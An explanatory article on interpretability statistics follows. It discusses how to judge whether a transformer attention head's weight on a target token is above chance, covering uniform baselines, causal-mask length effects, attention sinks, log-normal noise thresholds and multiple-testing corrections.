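# Choosing a null baseline for attention weights: uniform attention, softmax noise and detection thresholds

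## What does an attention weight measure, and what is "above chance"?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. For each position in a text, the head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions it can attend to and mixes information from them in proportion to their weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, often classify heads by where the weight goes. For instance, a head that puts most of its weight on the word just before the current one is called a previous-token head.

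An attention head gives some weight to every visible token, even those unrelated to its role, so a weight means little unless we know how large it would be by chance. The usual baseline is uniform attention, where each of n visible tokens gets a weight of 1/n. But real heads seldom spread attention evenly, and a token can get well over 1/n by chance. The alternative is to calculate or measure how large a weight chance alone can produce, and set the threshold there.

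### From logits to weights

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the version of attention that transformers use. Each head multiplies the token vectors by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. To find the weights for one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with each visible key and divides by √d, where d is the number of components in a key. The result is the logit, z. A function called softmax then turns the logits into weights:

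weight on token j = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The weights for one query token form a row that sums to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results.

In this example, the text is "The cat sat down", the query token is "down", and each key has four components, so √d = 2. The dot products are invented, and the remaining values are calculated.

| Key token | Dot product | Logit | exp(logit) | Attention weight |
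|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 4 | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.579 |
| cat | 0 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| sat | 2 | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.213 |
| down | 1 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.129 |
| Sum | | | 12.756 | 1 |

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets 2.72 times its weight, and a difference of 0.69 gives it twice the weight. Adding the same number to all four logits leaves the weights unchanged, so a weight only measures how a token's logit compares with the others in its row. Removing "The" from the row would raise the weight on "sat" from 0.21 to 0.51, with its logit still at 1.0.

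Dividing by √d keeps the logits from growing with the key dimension d. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, and dividing by √d would restore a variance of 1. Nothing keeps the variance at 1 once training starts, so the standard deviation of the logits within a row, the logit spread σ, can differ a good deal from one head to another.

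"Down" is the last token, so it can attend to all four tokens. In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask hides tokens after the query token by setting their logits to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of exactly 0. The row for "cat" therefore has two weights, and the row for "The" has one, which is always 1. The value of 1/n changes with the length of the row.

A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads running in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model widely used in interpretability research, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as moving information between tokens. The attention weights determine which tokens the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. A weight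 of 0.579 on "The" is therefore that token's share of the mixture. It doesn't measure how much the mixture matters to the model's prediction, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews evidence that heavily weighted tokens are often unimportant to that prediction.

### How heads get their names

The usual procedure has little to it. A researcher picks a target for each query token, such as the token just before it, then averages the weight on the target over many rows and applies a cut-off. With R rows, and t(r) for the target in row r, the score is

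S = (1/R) × [weight on t(1) in row 1 + … + weight on t(R) in row R]

The best-known application is to induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines by their behaviour on repeated random text. If the sequence A B occurred earlier and the current token is A again, an induction head attends to the earlier B, and its output makes B more likely as the next token. Only the first of these two behaviours concerns attention weights. To score it, Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times, and average the weights from tokens back to the matching places in earlier repeats. Their previous-token score is the average weight from each token to its predecessor in ordinary training text. They average both scores over 10 examples.

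Later work uses the same method with different sizes. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens repeated twice and averages the attention weight from each token in the second copy to the token after its first occurrence. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) uses 50 short passages of 64 tokens to sort 192 heads by four scores (previous token, induction, first token, and a five-token local window). It reports five induction heads, all in one layer.

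Raw scores from such different set-ups are hard to compare. Uniform attention would score about 0.0007 on the induction test with 1,000 repeated tokens but about 0.06 on a previous-token test over 64-token passages, only because the second test has shorter rows.

Cut-offs vary even more than prompts. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) selected heads by rank. They scored the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and looked at the ten highest scores for each role. The top previous-token head scored 0.988 and the tenth 0.330, and they labelled both as previous-token heads. For duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, the top score was 0.703, the third 0.133 and the tenth 0.023, and they kept only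 three heads. This was sensible, because a top-ten rule always returns ten heads, even when fewer perform the role. The labels also differ between studies. Of four heads that Wang and colleagues had earlier called induction heads in the same model, only two appear on the new list.

Using a ratio at least accounts for row length. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) divides the weight on the target positions by 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of targets. With one target and a long context, this is practically the lift, the weight divided by the uniform baseline. Xu assigns a head to a class when its highest ratio exceeds 30. To count a head as part of a circuit, a group of heads that together carry out a task, Xu requires a ratio of 50 for induction and 100 for previous-token attention. A much lower threshold of 2 serves as a first filter before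 more compute-intensive tests and lets through roughly 21–38% of heads. Xu chose the threshold of 50 because removing every head above it from one model eliminated that model's induction performance. That result justifies the threshold by the heads' effect on output, but it doesn't show how large a ratio a head with no preference for the target can reach.

### The vocabulary of testing

Testing whether an attention weight is above chance requires a null hypothesis, which is a definite statement that the effect being tested is absent. For an attention head, it could be that the target's logit has no systematic advantage over the logits of the other visible tokens. The null distribution describes how often a score takes each value when this hypothesis is true. Its width comes from softmax noise, the variation among weights that arises from logits unrelated to the role being tested.

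The p-value of an observed score is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least that large. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A detection threshold is the value that scores from the null distribution exceed only at a chosen rate, commonly 5%. A head with no preference whose score crosses the threshold is a false positive. Power is the probability that a head with a real preference of a given size crosses the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both false positives and power, and the usual way to gain power without more false positives is to collect more rows.

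The four-token row shows how these ideas differ from a plain ratio. Suppose we want to test whether the head favours the first word. "The" has a weight of 0.579, which is 2.3 times the uniform baseline of 0.25. If the null hypothesis is that the same four logits were equally likely to fall on the four tokens in any order, the first word gets the largest weight one time in four, so the p-value is 0.25. This is the smallest p-value the row can give, so a test at the 5% threshold has no power, however strongly the head favours first words.

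### One weight, one average, the largest of many averages

Averaging over more rows makes smaller lifts detectable. Suppose 50 rows each have the same four weights in a fresh random order, and we average the weight on the first word. Large and small values cancel, so the average stays close to 0.25 and exceeds 0.30 only about 5% of the time. A lift of 1.2 over 50 rows would therefore count as a detection, although a lift of 2.3 in one row did not.

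Testing more heads also produces more false positives. Suppose a model has 144 independent heads like this one, none with any preference. About seven will exceed the 0.30 threshold by chance. The highest average among the 144 heads will exceed 0.32 in about half of such experiments and 0.35 in about 5% of them.

The 5% threshold therefore depends on which statistic is tested, even when the noise is the same. In this toy case, a single weight has no usable threshold, one head's average over 50 rows has a threshold of 0.30, and the largest of 144 such averages has a threshold of 0.35. The 0.30 threshold applies if the researcher chose the head in advance, perhaps from an earlier experiment on other prompts. If the researcher computed all 144 averages and then picked the largest, the threshold is 0.35, even if the write-up mentions only one head.

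Testing for several roles also increases the number of comparisons. Xu screens for six standard patterns, which would give 864 scores across 144 heads, and acknowledges that searching through many candidate patterns would by itself create this multiple-testing problem.

### A head at twice the uniform baseline

In a hypothetical case of realistic scale, a model has 144 heads, and a researcher runs 50 prompts through it and takes one query token from each. Each query can attend to 1,000 tokens, exactly one of which is the target, so the uniform baseline is 0.001. For one head, the mean weight on the target over the 50 prompts is 0.002, a lift of 2.

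This head's lift of 2 is negligible by most of the standards above. It is far below Xu's threshold of 30, and the weakest head that Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled a previous-token head had a score more than 150 times as high, though in much shorter rows. The head is right at the threshold for Xu's first filter. That threshold was above the 99th percentile of scores on randomly chosen targets in every model on Xu's panel. But that result comes from Xu's models and prompts, and a ratio that is rare there may be common in another model with only 50 rows to average.

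If the other 999 logits in a row were all equal, the target's logit would have to be only 0.69 higher to give it a weight of 0.002. Ordinary variation among logits could produce a lead of that size in a single row, but it is much less obvious that it could do so on average across 50 separate prompts.

The mean also doesn't show how the 50 weights are distributed. Two very different sets of weights could have the same mean and lift. All 50 could be close to 0.002, so that the excess is small but consistent across prompts. Or 49 could be 0.001 and one 0.051, so that the whole excess comes from a single prompt.

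We can't tell from the figures so far whether the head is specialised, meaning that it has a definite role involving the target token. To tell, we would need to know how much the weights in this head's rows vary when the target plays no special part, and whether the researcher had singled out this head before seeing the other 143 averages.

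## What does a comparison with uniform attention show?

For a head with no preference, 1/n is the right average weight, however noisy the head is. The proof assumes that the visible tokens are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves the joint distribution of their logits unchanged. Softmax treats every place in a row alike, so shuffling the logits shuffles the weights in the same way, a property that *Logicbreaks* (2024) states as a lemma. The weights are therefore exchangeable too, and two lines finish the argument:

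1. Every token has the same expected weight, m.
2. The n weights in a row sum to 1, so n × m = 1 and m = 1/n.

If the logits in the four-token row for "down" fall on the tokens in random order, "The" gets each of the four weights equally often, and its average weight is (0.579 + 0.078 + 0.213 + 0.129)/4 = 0.25. The expected lift is then 1, as is the expected average of lifts over many rows. This doesn't require the logits to be independent or follow any particular distribution.

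### The same average with different spreads

The proof does not cover how far individual weights differ from 1/n. Each of the three hypothetical heads below attends over 100 tokens and is not biased toward the target.

| How the head spreads its weight in each row | Average weight on target | Chance of a lift of 2 or more in one row | Chance of a mean lift of 2 or more over 50 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
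| 0.01 on every token | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 on each of 50 random tokens | 0.01 | 50% | practically 0 |
| 1 on a single random token | 0.01 | 1% | 39% |

"Twice uniform" therefore has no fixed meaning. The head that picks a single random token reaches a mean lift of 2 if it picks the target in one row out of 50, while the head that always gives the target 0.01 has a lift of 1 in every row.

Because weights can't be negative, a lift that averages 1 can reach c in at most 1/c of cases (Markov's inequality). Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% from the average alone therefore requires a threshold of 20. By the same rule, Xu's ratio of 30 keeps the rate below 3.4% for one head and one pattern fixed in advance, provided that the ratio averages 1 when there is no preference. To justify a lower threshold, a researcher would need to know the lift's spread, which depends mainly on the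 spread of the logits.

### Testing the mean lift

Researchers first used the uniform baseline informally, on BERT, a 2018 language model in which every token can attend to every other. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reported that over half of the attention in layers 6–10 went to the separator token, which marks the end of each segment. It noted that a token appearing twice in a 128-token input would normally get about 1/64 of the attention, so the separator's share is a lift of more than 32 over uniform attention.

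Smaller effects needed a rule, and each study had its own. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, point out that Voita and colleagues called a head local if its largest weight fell on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, but called it syntactic if it beat a simple positional rule by at least 10%. Pande and colleagues wanted one score for every role. For each query token they define an "attention sieve", the set of tokens that a head with a given role should attend to. The sieve for a local head might be the five tokens within a distance of two, and the sieve for a syntactic head is the set of tokens that a parser links to the query grammatically. Their sieve bias score is

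(mean weight on the sieve tokens) / (mean weight on all tokens in the input)

Since the weights sum to 1, the denominator is 1/n, and the score is simply the lift.

They computed the score for the 144 heads of BERT after further training on each of four language tasks, using 1,000 inputs per task. The scores for a single head were skewed and varied widely across inputs. One head averaged at least 3, but the data didn't support the claim that its true mean exceeded 3. They concluded that outliers inflate averages enough to make heads appear to have roles they don't have.

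Their remedy is a one-tailed test. The null hypothesis is that the head's mean lift over all possible inputs is at most τ, a threshold that the researcher chooses. With N inputs and a standard deviation of s among their lifts, the test statistic is

z = (mean lift − τ) / (s/√N)

and they assign the role if the p-value is below 0.05, which means z above 1.645.

This test accounts for variation across inputs, which a plain average ignores, so it can separate the two versions of the hypothetical head whose average weight is twice the uniform baseline. If all 50 weights are close to 0.002, and the lifts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the test rejects any τ up to about 1.95. If 49 weights are 0.001 and one is 0.051, the mean lift is still 2, but the standard deviation is 7.1, and the test cannot reject even τ = 1 (z = 1, p = 0.16). This p-value is rough because the normal approximation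 behind it is poor when one of only 50 values is such an extreme outlier.

Pande and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with uniform attention leaves the researcher to choose the threshold τ. They suggest that 2 would be reasonable but choose 3, because the mean score across all heads, roles and inputs was about 2.8, which rounds up to 3. But that mean comes from trained heads, many of which have real preferences, so we can't use it to estimate what a head without a preference would score.

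They also cite how cleanly the test divided the heads, with only 1.8% of p-values between 0.05 and 0.95. I would expect a similar split for most values of τ. With 1,000 inputs, a p-value falls in that range only when the mean lift is within 0.052 standard deviations of τ. For a standard deviation of 2, that means a mean lift between 2.9 and 3.1.

τ = 3 is also not equally strict for every role. If k of n tokens are in the sieve, the lift can't exceed n/k. In a 128-token input, the maximum is 25.6 for a five-token local sieve, 64 for a sieve of two separator tokens, and 2 for a sieve containing the query's own sentence when that sentence fills half the input. The last maximum is below τ, but Pande and colleagues report heads with this same-sentence role, so they presumably averaged the scores or counted the tokens in a way that raises it.

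They assume, without measuring it, that a randomly initialised head would attend roughly equally to all tokens and so score about 1. The average score is 1 whenever tokens are exchangeable, even for a head that puts all its attention on one random token. Equal weights are therefore a much stronger assumption than equal expected weights.

### Rows of different lengths

In BERT, every row for a given input has the same length. In a model with a causal mask, the query at position i sees only i tokens, so its uniform baseline is 1/i. Over a text of 100 tokens, a head that always spreads its attention evenly has a previous-token score of

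(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) / 99 = 0.042

Dividing this by 1/100 would give a head with no preference a lift of 4.2, enough to pass a test at τ = 3. More inputs would only make the result look more certain. Nearly half of the score comes from the ten earliest queries that have a predecessor.

The size of the error depends on the score and the length of the text, T. These values are calculated for perfectly even attention:

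| Quantity | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| Previous-token score, all queries | 0.042 | 0.0065 |
| First-token score, all queries | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| First-token score, second half of queries only | 0.014 | 0.0014 |

The simplest correction is to divide each weight by its own row's 1/n and average the lifts. Another is to divide the mean weight by the mean of 1/n over the same rows. Both give 1 for uniform attention, but they can disagree about other heads. For example, if a head gives the previous token a weight of 0.042 in every row, regardless of length, its mean lift is about 2.2 but the ratio of the means is 1. A study should state which method it uses, because the first gives more influence to long rows and the second to short ones.

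In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) used inputs of 40 tokens and averaged the weight on the first token over only the second half of the queries, noting that early queries have few alternatives and would inflate the score. Excluding the first half lowers the score for uniform attention from 0.107 to 0.034. Their measured average, over all heads in layers 4–11 of GPT-2 small, was 0.563, far above both uniform-attention scores.

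*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses a different correction. It studies Mamba, an alternative to the transformer whose layers researchers can rewrite as attention matrices, and averages the weight on token k only over the T − k + 1 queries that can see it. This keeps masked zeros out of the average, but short rows still count as much as long ones. The formula would give the first token 0.052 and the last token 0.010 for uniform attention in a transformer with a 100-token input.

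A fixed cut-off on raw weights has the same problem. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a common score for sinks, the average weight on the first token over all queries. The first token counts as a sink if this score exceeds a threshold. They try a range of thresholds, each set so that a chosen share of heads exceeds it, and collect scores on texts of 10 to 3,000 tokens. Uniform attention would score 0.29 on the shortest texts and 0.003 on the longest.

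The correction seldom changes how strong heads are classified. On the 200-token sequences of Yamagiwa and colleagues, uniform attention has a previous-token score of 0.025, and the weakest head they labelled a previous-token head scored 13 times that. They also score "identity heads", which attend to the query token itself, by the average weight on the diagonal of the attention matrix. Uniform attention scores 0.029 on this measure, almost six times 1/200.

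The number of visible tokens can differ between layers too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that alternate between layers with full attention and layers restricted to a window of 128 tokens. For a query at position 10,000, the uniform baseline is 0.0001 in a full-attention layer and 0.0078 in a windowed one.

### Heads that park their weight on the first token

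The causal mask changes n, but the proof still holds. An attention sink, a token that receives a large weight almost regardless of content, violates the assumption of exchangeability. In GPT-2 small, the first token receives a large weight because of its position. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the first position's encoding with the second's, the average weight on the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.017, but when they blanked out the word at that position, it fell only to 0.561.

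Suppose the first of 100 tokens is a sink that receives 0.8 of the attention. The other 99 share the remaining 0.2, about 0.002 each. A weight of 0.01 on one of them looks like chance because it equals 1/n, but it is about five times an equal share of what remains. Ignoring the sink therefore reduces statistical power. A head with no preference among the other tokens has an expected lift of only 0.2 on each, so a real preference must raise a token's weight about fivefold just to reach the uniform baseline.

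If s is the weight on the sink, the sink-adjusted baseline is

(1 − s) / (n − 1)

Dividing the remaining weights by 1 − s gives exactly the weights that softmax would have produced if the sink were not in the row, just as removing "The" raised the weight on "sat" from 0.21 to 0.51. If the other n − 1 tokens are exchangeable among themselves, the proof then applies to them.

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) already made this adjustment when measuring how widely each head spread its attention. It found that 57% of GPT-2 small's attention on Wikipedia sentences went to the first token, and over 97% in some heads, so it excluded this "null attention" and rescaled the rest. It also left out query tokens that gave the first token more than 90% of their attention, because the remaining weights would have had a disproportionate influence. The same precaution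 makes sense for lift. If the sink takes 0.99 of a 100-token row, a weight of 0.001 on the target has an adjusted lift of about 10 but supplies only a thousandth of the mixture.

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) reports a newer GPT-2 measurement, which compares the attention that the first token and the next three receive from queries at the ninth token onward. These queries can all attend to the first four tokens, so the causal mask affects the four equally. The first token received an attention weight of 0.403, and the next three received 0.003 on average.

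The gap is more than a hundredfold, so the first token clearly doesn't belong in the same null distribution as its neighbours. If the texts were 512 tokens long, as in these researchers' main GPT-2 geometry measurement, uniform attention would give each of the four positions about 0.008. The second token could then receive twice its usual weight and still be below the uniform baseline.

The sink weight has to be measured on the head and rows under test, because it varies too much between models to reuse. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of attention in a standard model and 83% in one of its layers. Adding a learned gate that can scale down each head's output reduced these figures to 4.8% and 4%. If the remaining attention in that layer were split evenly in a 100-token row, the drop from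 83% to 4% would raise each other token's weight from 0.0017 to 0.0097.

In some models, a row of attention weights doesn't sum to 1. The gpt-oss models have a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which OpenAI says lets a head attend to no token. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) writes this bias as an extra term eˢ, where s is here a learned number, and traces it to a 2023 proposal by Miller that added a constant. Adding 1 to the denominator of the "down" row would bring its total weight to 0.927 and the even share (the total divided by n) to 0.232. "The" would get 0.537, still 2.3 times the even share, so dividing each weight by the even share preserves the lift.

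The extra term doesn't necessarily remove the need for a first-token correction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, whose strength rose and fell from layer to layer. The paper suggests that this variation may occur because the windowed layers often can't attend to the first token.

An ordinary token can also receive more attention because of its position. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the modifier before it that settles its meaning. A previous-token head would score well on this test even if it were insensitive to meaning. So for each sentence, the study subtracted the head's general previous-token attention from its attention to the modifier, then tested whether the difference was above zero. In a model with 410 million parameters, 11 heads passed. The appropriate centre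 for the null distribution here was the head's general previous-token attention, which 1/n doesn't capture.

### Reasons to keep 1/n

The uniform baseline requires only a count of the visible tokens, and it removes much of the effect of length. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if δ is the difference between the largest and smallest logits in a row of n tokens, every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. As n grows with δ fixed, all weights must shrink towards zero, but the limits on lift don't change. Veličković and colleagues also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On larger sets its weights became more uniform, although the task was the same.

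The same bound limits the lift each head can reach. Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. A head with that range can't exceed a lift of about 296, or a weight of 0.074 in a 4,000-token row. The head with the narrowest range, 2.28, can't exceed a lift of 9.8, so it couldn't meet Xu's cut-off of 30 on that text.

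Lift is steadiest across lengths when the preference is small. Suppose the target's logit exceeds all the others, which are equal, by a fixed amount g:

| Logit advantage g | Visible tokens | Weight on target | Lift | Weight on target / mean weight on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 100 | 0.020 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.69 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 148 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 129 | 148 |

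For a sharp head, lift rises with length because its maximum, n, also rises. The ratio in the last column is always e^g, so it is the better unit for comparing strong preferences across texts. This ratio isn't interchangeable with lift. Pande and colleagues describe τ = 3 as three times the attention on tokens outside the sieve. But if the sieve holds five of 25 tokens, a lift of 3 means attention of 0.12 on each sieve token and 0.02 on each of the others, a ratio of six.

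High multiples of uniform can also be impossible in short texts. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives a definition in which a sink is a token whose cumulative attention exceeds the mean by a large factor, which one work sets to 1,000. Each token's row of attention weights sums to 1, so the mean cumulative attention is 1 and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With that factor, a text of under 1,000 tokens can't contain a sink.

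Uniform attention can also mark one end of a scale. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) measures how widely a head spreads its weight with a normalised entropy, which is 0 when one token gets all the weight and 1 when attention is uniform over the visible tokens. This puts rows of different lengths on a common scale without assuming what attention would look like by chance.

Lift is useful as an effect size, reported beside the test result. With 1,000 inputs and a standard deviation of 2, a mean lift of 1.11 is enough to reject τ = 1 at the 5% level. The p-value alone does not show that the head gives its target only 11% more attention than an even share, on average.

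## How large do weights get when a head has no preference?

Once we assume a distribution for the logits, their spread σ determines how widely lifts scatter around their average of 1. The simplest assumption is that all n logits in a row, including the target's, are independent draws from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

### From Gaussian logits to log-normal weights

Write a token's logit as μ + σz, where μ is the mean of the distribution and z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The null distribution of the token's lift then takes three steps:

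1. Lift is n times the weight, which equals exp(μ + σz) divided by the average of exp(logit) over the row.
2. In a long row, that average is close to its expected value, exp(μ + σ²/2).
3. Dividing cancels μ and leaves lift ≈ exp(σz − σ²/2).

The logarithm of the lift is Gaussian, so the lift is log-normal. Its mean is 1 because the weights are exchangeable. Its median is exp(−σ²/2), which is below 1 because a few large weights balance many small ones.

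Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva (2023), in *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration*, derived this distribution while designing a substitute for softmax attention that needs less computation. They assume that the components of queries and keys are Gaussian with mean zero, that there are enough components for the dot products to be nearly Gaussian too, that n is large, and that σ is moderate. They follow Fenton (1960) in treating the softmax denominator, a sum of log-normal variables, as log-normal itself. They checked that approximation for σ² between 0.2 and 1.2, or σ between about 0.45 and 1.1.

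Their σ describes a whole attention matrix. Each row has a single query, so under their assumptions the row's σ is proportional to the length of that query vector. Rows of the same head can therefore have different spreads.

To get a threshold, replace z with the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th:

threshold lift = exp(σz_q − σ²/2)

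These values hold for one token, fixed in advance, in one long row:

| σ | Median lift | Share above uniform | Share above twice uniform | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 40% | 5.1% | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 31% | 11.6% | 3.1 | 6.2 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 16% | 8.9% | 3.6 | 14.2 | 65 |

A lift of 2 in a single row is right at the 5% threshold for a head with σ = 0.5 and unremarkable for a head with σ = 1. The thresholds differ much more at stricter levels. The hypothetical head whose whole excess came from one prompt gave the target a weight of 0.051 among 1,000 tokens. The chance of noise producing a weight that large at least once in 50 prompts is about 0.02% if σ is 1 and about 7% if σ is 2.

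It is hard to say which row of the table is typical. Veličković and colleagues measured an average logit range in Gemma 2B that would correspond to a σ of about 0.8 if the logits were Gaussian, but individual heads can be far from that average.

The 95th percentile peaks at about 3.9 when σ is 1.645 and falls back to 1 when σ is 3.3, because by then the noise consists of very large weights on very few tokens. A researcher who doesn't know σ can therefore use the peak as a threshold. If the logits are Gaussian and the row is long, a lift above 3.9 on a token chosen beforehand is significant at the 5% level for every σ, and a lift above 15 is significant at the 1% level. The corresponding thresholds from Markov's inequality are 20 and 100. By the same calculation, at most 12% of noise weights exceed twice the uniform weight, and at most 0.5% exceed Xu's ratio of 30.

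The second step of the derivation needs a long row, and how long depends on σ. The average of exp(logit) varies from row to row with a relative standard deviation of

√((exp(σ²) − 1)/n)

For 1,000 tokens this is 4% at σ = 1 and 23% at σ = 2. For 100 tokens it is 13% at σ = 1 and 73% at σ = 2. The table's bottom row is therefore only a rough guide to short prompts.

Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, tested a formula that depends on the same step. They used it to predict how many of 10,000 Gaussian logits are needed to hold 99% of the weight, then simulated 1,000 rows for each σ. The prediction was 9,077 tokens at σ = 1 and 6,280 at σ = 2, and the simulated averages were within one token of both. At σ = 3 the prediction was 2,503 and the average was 2,585, a gap of 3%. They report an error below 0.1% for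 every σ up to 3, but their results support that only up to about σ = 2.2.

### The largest weight in a row

All these thresholds assume that the researcher chose the token before looking at the weights. Someone who scans an attention map and picks the brightest cell has selected the largest of n draws, which has a different distribution from a single draw.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal values has a median of about 3.2. With σ = 1, the largest lift in a row of 1,000 tokens is typically exp(3.2 − 0.5), or about 15, which is a weight of 0.015. In one row out of 20 it exceeds 29. A lift of 15 is above the 99.9th percentile for a preselected token, yet about half of pure noise rows contain a lift at least that large. With σ = 2, the largest weight is typically about 0.08, or 80 times uniform, and three or four tokens in each row exceed Xu's ratio of 30, so that ratio is a demanding test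 only if the target was fixed in advance, not if it was picked for having the largest weight in the row.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, worked out a threshold that a predictable number of noise weights will exceed. They were studying when a language model can discard stored keys and values, and wanted to know what a map with a few bright entries proves. For independent Gaussian logits, their threshold is

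(1/n) × exp(σz* − σ²/2)

where z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability (ln n)/n. This is the quantile formula again, with a tail rate that shrinks as the row gets longer. Since n tokens each have a chance of (ln n)/n, the expected number above the threshold is ln n, and Yang and Li prove that the ratio of the actual number to ln n approaches 1 in long rows.

For σ = 1, the calculated values are:

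| Visible tokens | Typical largest lift | Typical largest weight | Yang and Li's threshold, as a lift | Noise weights above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 0.071 | 3.3 | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 | 7.1 | about 7 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 0.0027 | 14 | about 9 |

The largest lift grows as the row gets longer, even though σ is constant and the largest weight shrinks. So in a longer prompt, the token that gets the most weight by chance has a weight that is a larger multiple of 1/n.

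The bright tokens also hold less of the attention than they appear to in a heat map. In the 1,000-token case, the roughly seven weights above the threshold add up to about 7% of the total. Yang and Li calculate that at σ = 1 it takes about 61% of the tokens to reach 90% of the weight, and the formula of Tzachristas and colleagues gives the same result.

The Gaussian assumption matters a great deal. Yang and Li also prove a more general bound for independent logits whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Under this bound, at most a logarithmic number of weights in a row exceed a certain threshold. With σ = 1, 1,000 tokens and a failure probability of up to 10%, that threshold is 8.6, which no weight can reach because attention weights cannot exceed 1. Yang and Li acknowledge that the general bound can be uninformative in this way.

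### When noise looks like sharp attention

The log-normal approximation fails once σ is large enough for a few tokens to dominate the sum in the denominator. This threshold is simple to derive.

A token whose logit is u standard deviations above the mean contributes an amount proportional to exp(σu) to the sum. The frequency of such tokens is proportional to exp(−u²/2). The product, exp(σu − u²/2), is largest at u = σ, so most of the sum should come from tokens about σ standard deviations above the mean. Up to a modest factor, a row has n × exp(−σ²/2) of them. At σ = 1 and n = 1,000 that is hundreds of tokens, and their average is stable. The number falls to 1 when

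σ = √(2 ln n)

which is about 3.7 for 1,000 tokens. Beyond this point a typical row has no tokens at the height that was supposed to supply most of the sum. The few largest logits that happen to be present take most of the weight instead.

Physicists know this model as the random energy model, which Derrida introduced in 1980 to describe disordered magnetic materials, and they call the change condensation or freezing. In *Attention over noisy examples*, Alemanno (2026) applied it to a version of the Hopfield network, a model of associative memory, in which the update is a single softmax attention step. The network stores M noisy copies of each of several hidden patterns and uses the copies as keys. The query is a new noisy copy of one of these patterns. Given the query, the logits of the M stored copies of its pattern are independent Gaussian values around a common mean, so none of those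 copies has a systematic advantage over the others.

To measure how many copies share the weight, Alemanno uses the participation ratio:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

It is M when all M weights are equal and 1 when one copy has all the weight. Simulations with different network sizes, noise levels and values of M all matched the random energy model's curve, with no fitted parameters.

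In groups of realistic size, the effective number falls gradually, starting noticeably at σ of about 1. At the critical spread √(2 ln M), it is still three to six copies (21% of M for 16 copies, 7% for 64 and 2% for 256). At twice the critical spread, it is about 2. Even at σ = 10, it averaged 1.65 in groups of 256, so some rows still split their weight.

A head with a large σ can therefore produce attention rows in which one or two tokens receive nearly all the weight, even though those tokens are unrelated to the role being tested. The extreme case is the head in the earlier example, which put a weight of 1 on a single random token. A sharp row is evidence that σ is large, but evidence of a role has to come from where the weight falls and whether it falls there again on other prompts.

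Trained heads do become this sharp. In a small RoBERTa model with one head per layer, Nahshan and colleagues found that 1/σ fell during training and that the entropy of the attention weights in the middle layers dropped to nearly zero, so almost all the weight in a row went to one token. The measurement doesn't distinguish useful choices of token from arbitrary ones.

Short prompts are more prone to the problem because the critical spread rises with length, from 3.0 for 100 tokens to 3.7 for 1,000 and 4.3 for 10,000. Yang and Li show that if the weight matrices are fixed and the token vectors are bounded, the scale of the logits can't keep growing with the length of the text. A head with σ = 3.5 would be above the critical spread on a 100-token test prompt but below it on a 10,000-token document.

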